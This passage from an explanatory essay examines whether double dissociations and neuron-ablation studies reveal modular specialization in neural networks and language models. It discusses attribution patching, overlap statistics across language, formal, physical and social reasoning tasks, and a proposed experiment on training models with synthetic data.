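Damage to a single set of connections can also produce opposite losses. Malharin and colleagues trained ten copies of a simpler network on 80 words, then made ten copies of each and removed connections at random, which gave them 100 simulated patients. Removing connections between letters and meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse with concrete words. A researcher who saw only one patient of each kind could have mistaken the pair for evidence of separate parts. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes the same argument about another network,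 whose apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve.

These accidents may be less common in brains than in small simulations. Bullinaria found that in small networks a single unit can matter so much that losing it produces an arbitrary pattern of failures. The accidental double dissociations disappeared when he made the networks larger, sometimes giving them hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required. Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not generally a reliable guide to the mind's structure, although particular cases can still count for or against a theory.

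### Why a model's test scores are weaker evidence

Two undamaged models can have opposite strengths, as o1 and QVQ-72B did when Li and colleagues tested their understanding of other people's intentions and viewpoints. The same scores in two patients would be a striking double dissociation.

But neuropsychologists assume that their patients' brains were organized in much the same way before the damage, and that the patients once had the abilities they lost. Neither assumption is safe for two models from different developers. A model that fails a task may never have learned it, and the other model may just have had more training on it.

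A single mechanism can also succeed on common inputs and fail on rare ones, as GPT-4 did with ciphers. If two identical networks were trained, one mostly on ciphers that shift letters by 13 places and the other mostly on ciphers that shift them by 12, each would do better with the cipher that dominated its training, even if each used the same neurons for every cipher.

Bullinaria demonstrated something similar with a network that used the same units for 200 patterns that followed a rule and 20 exceptions to it. Damage usually destroyed the exceptions first, but if they had come up often enough in training, it destroyed the regular patterns first. When exceptions came up about 30 times as often, light damage removed mostly regular patterns and heavier damage removed mostly exceptions.

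Researchers can't learn anything about a model's parts from a gap between two of its scores. They have to look inside the model and interfere with it, which is much easier to do with a model than with a brain.

### Finding the neurons that matter

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Eight language tasks tested grammar and word meaning, and 20 formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tasks tested reasoning about physical events, and another nine tested reasoning about people. The researchers tested six openly available models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 123 billion weights.

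Every question came in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons responsible for the difference, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which gives each neuron a score:

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on each version, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. The last term is how steeply that preference rises with the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the slope is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it has no effect on the verb, however strongly it reacts to "keys", or if it reacts equally to both versions.

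The score estimates what would happen if the researchers swapped the neuron's activity between the two versions. Making every swap separately would be very slow, since these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons, but the researchers can calculate the slopes for all of them together.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When a program grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its groups nearly matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

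These figures show only loose specialization. If each task has 2,000 important neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 457 of them, so even tasks in the same domain mostly use different neurons. An overlap of 3.0% means about 117 shared neurons, whereas two random sets of that size drawn from two million would share only about two. The contrast also shrinks when more neurons are included. With the top 5%, the overlaps were 14.1% and 10.2%.

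### Damaging a model on purpose

Attribution patching only estimates which neurons matter, so Han and colleagues tested the estimates by ablation, interfering with chosen neurons to see what fails. They identified the important neurons for one task. Then, while the model worked on a different task, they replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

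| Neurons from | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 25.9-point average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the pairs of tasks within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1 points, still about eight times the loss across domains. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

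Han and colleagues found a double dissociation between language and physical reasoning in a single model. They asked it how heat affects a rubber band. When they switched off its language neurons, it made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right, and when they switched off its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms than opposite scores from two different models, because both failures came from the same trained network and the researchers knew which neurons they had changed.

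However, the main ablation differs from brain damage because it gives the model misleading information as well as removing useful information. Han and colleagues compared ablation methods in only one model. Setting its formal reasoning neurons to zero lowered performance within that domain by only 6.2 points, while giving them misleading activity lowered it by 32.9 points. With every method, losses were larger within domains than across them, so the specialization seems real, but the model could often do the tasks without those neurons.

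### Could the tasks themselves explain the result?

Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, to check whether their method would produce the four groups in any model. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but nearly always failed the others. The analysis separated language from the rest but showed little sign of separate kinds of reasoning, so the method doesn't produce the four groups in every model. But GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, which left few relevant neurons to find. Testing a larger model at several points in its training would be more informative.

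Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical questions mention objects and materials, while social questions mention people and feelings, so the neurons might be responding to the topic. To check this, the researchers grouped the tasks by similarity of wording or meaning, using four measures. The best measure scored 0.39 for matching the four domains, half the neurons' score. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers adjusted for each measure, although adjusting for the one based on whole sentences made the effect much smaller. Similar meaning probably explains some but not all of the overlap.

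The match with the human brain is less certain than the match with the four domains. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on what is known about each brain network, but many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares models and brains more directly, using models specialized in one domain to predict activity in the brain system for that domain.

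Earlier studies had found less clear divisions. *The LLM Language Network* (2025), by Badr AlKhamissi and co-authors, used a method from brain imaging to find neurons in language models that respond more to language than to a control condition. According to Han and colleagues' summary, damaging these neurons made the models worse at language tasks, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. A later study by AlKhamissi and co-authors found sets of neurons that responded to different kinds of reasoning but didn't test whether the sets overlapped or what happened when they were removed. Michael Hanna and co-authors (2026) found that the mechanisms for grammar and word meaning were partly separate from those for reasoning and knowledge.

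Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement, since a neuron can respond to a task without affecting the answer. Researchers who use attribution patching look for an effect on the answer from the start.

### Is modularity a general property of intelligence?

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity, the division of a system into specialized parts, may be a general property of intelligent systems. They compare it to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve the same feature because they face the same problem. Bats and birds both have wings, but their last common ancestor couldn't fly, so wings must be a good way to fly and not just an inherited trait.

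The best argument for their suggestion is that models have no metabolism. One explanation for the brain's specialized networks is that they save energy, because only a few neurons need to be active for any one task. Nothing in a language model's training penalizes it for using more neurons. If models specialize anyway, saving energy can't be the only possible cause of specialization.

Han and colleagues instead propose that specialization prevents interference. Training on one task can worsen performance on another if their gradients conflict, and giving the two tasks separate neurons avoids this. But separate neurons also prevent tasks from helping each other, so this account predicts specialization only where tasks conflict.

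The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code share many neurons, but Yang and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and programming conflicted more than those for any other pair of subjects. These conflicts were small and came from reinforcement learning, whereas most specialization may develop during pretraining.

The comparison with wings has a more serious weakness. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains already have these specialized networks, whereas bats evolved wings independently of birds. Models can pick up human biases from text, and they might pick up a human division of labour in the same way. People write about equations, machinery and other people's feelings in different kinds of documents, so a model could develop separate neurons for each subject. Han and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.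 Under Bartha's test, we must rule out this sort of known difference before carrying a conclusion from one case to another.

The six models had very similar patterns of overlap, but they also have similar designs and probably learned from much of the same text. Testing all six therefore doesn't solve the problem, because they are closer to six related examples than to six independent ones.

Networks trained without text are better evidence. Han and colleagues cite one that learned to recognize both faces and objects and developed a separate subnetwork for each. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied small networks trained on 11 simple tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction to a signal or choosing the stronger of two signals. Specialization depended on the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's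 input into its output. With one function, 74% of neurons specialized in one of those two tasks, and damaging them produced a clear double dissociation. With another, only 30% specialized, and damaging them produced no double dissociation.

The second kind of network still kept the tasks apart, but in combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is $x + y$ and another's is $x - y$, where one task needs $x$ and the other needs $y$. Neither neuron specializes, but their sum depends only on $x$ and their difference only on $y$. Saha and colleagues found a double dissociation when they removed combinations like these. They found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models, but they did so by measuring which sentences produced similar activity in each combination, without damaging the models.

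A network that performs several different tasks therefore need not develop specialized neurons. Specialized combinations of neurons may be much more common, but there are far more combinations to search than single neurons, so finding some is less surprising. Saha and colleagues report control experiments that suggest their method reveals existing structure rather than creating it.

### An experiment that could decide

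Researchers could test whether models' specialization comes from human text by training large networks on data that no person wrote. A program could generate physical events, games between simulated players with hidden beliefs, and calculations, and describe them in an artificial language. The researchers would independently vary whether two tasks need conflicting computations and whether the tasks appear in the same documents with the same vocabulary.

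If interference between tasks causes specialization, a model should develop separate neurons or combinations of neurons for conflicting tasks, even when its training documents always mix them. If the way documents group tasks causes it, the divisions should follow that grouping, and tasks that always appear together should share neurons even if they conflict. Researchers would need to use several activation functions and test combinations of neurons as well as single ones, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of a design choice for a general law.

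Even if the experiment supported interference, it would not show that every intelligent system needs the four human divisions. The experimenters would have chosen the tasks, and a network given tasks that conflict in other ways might divide its work quite differently.
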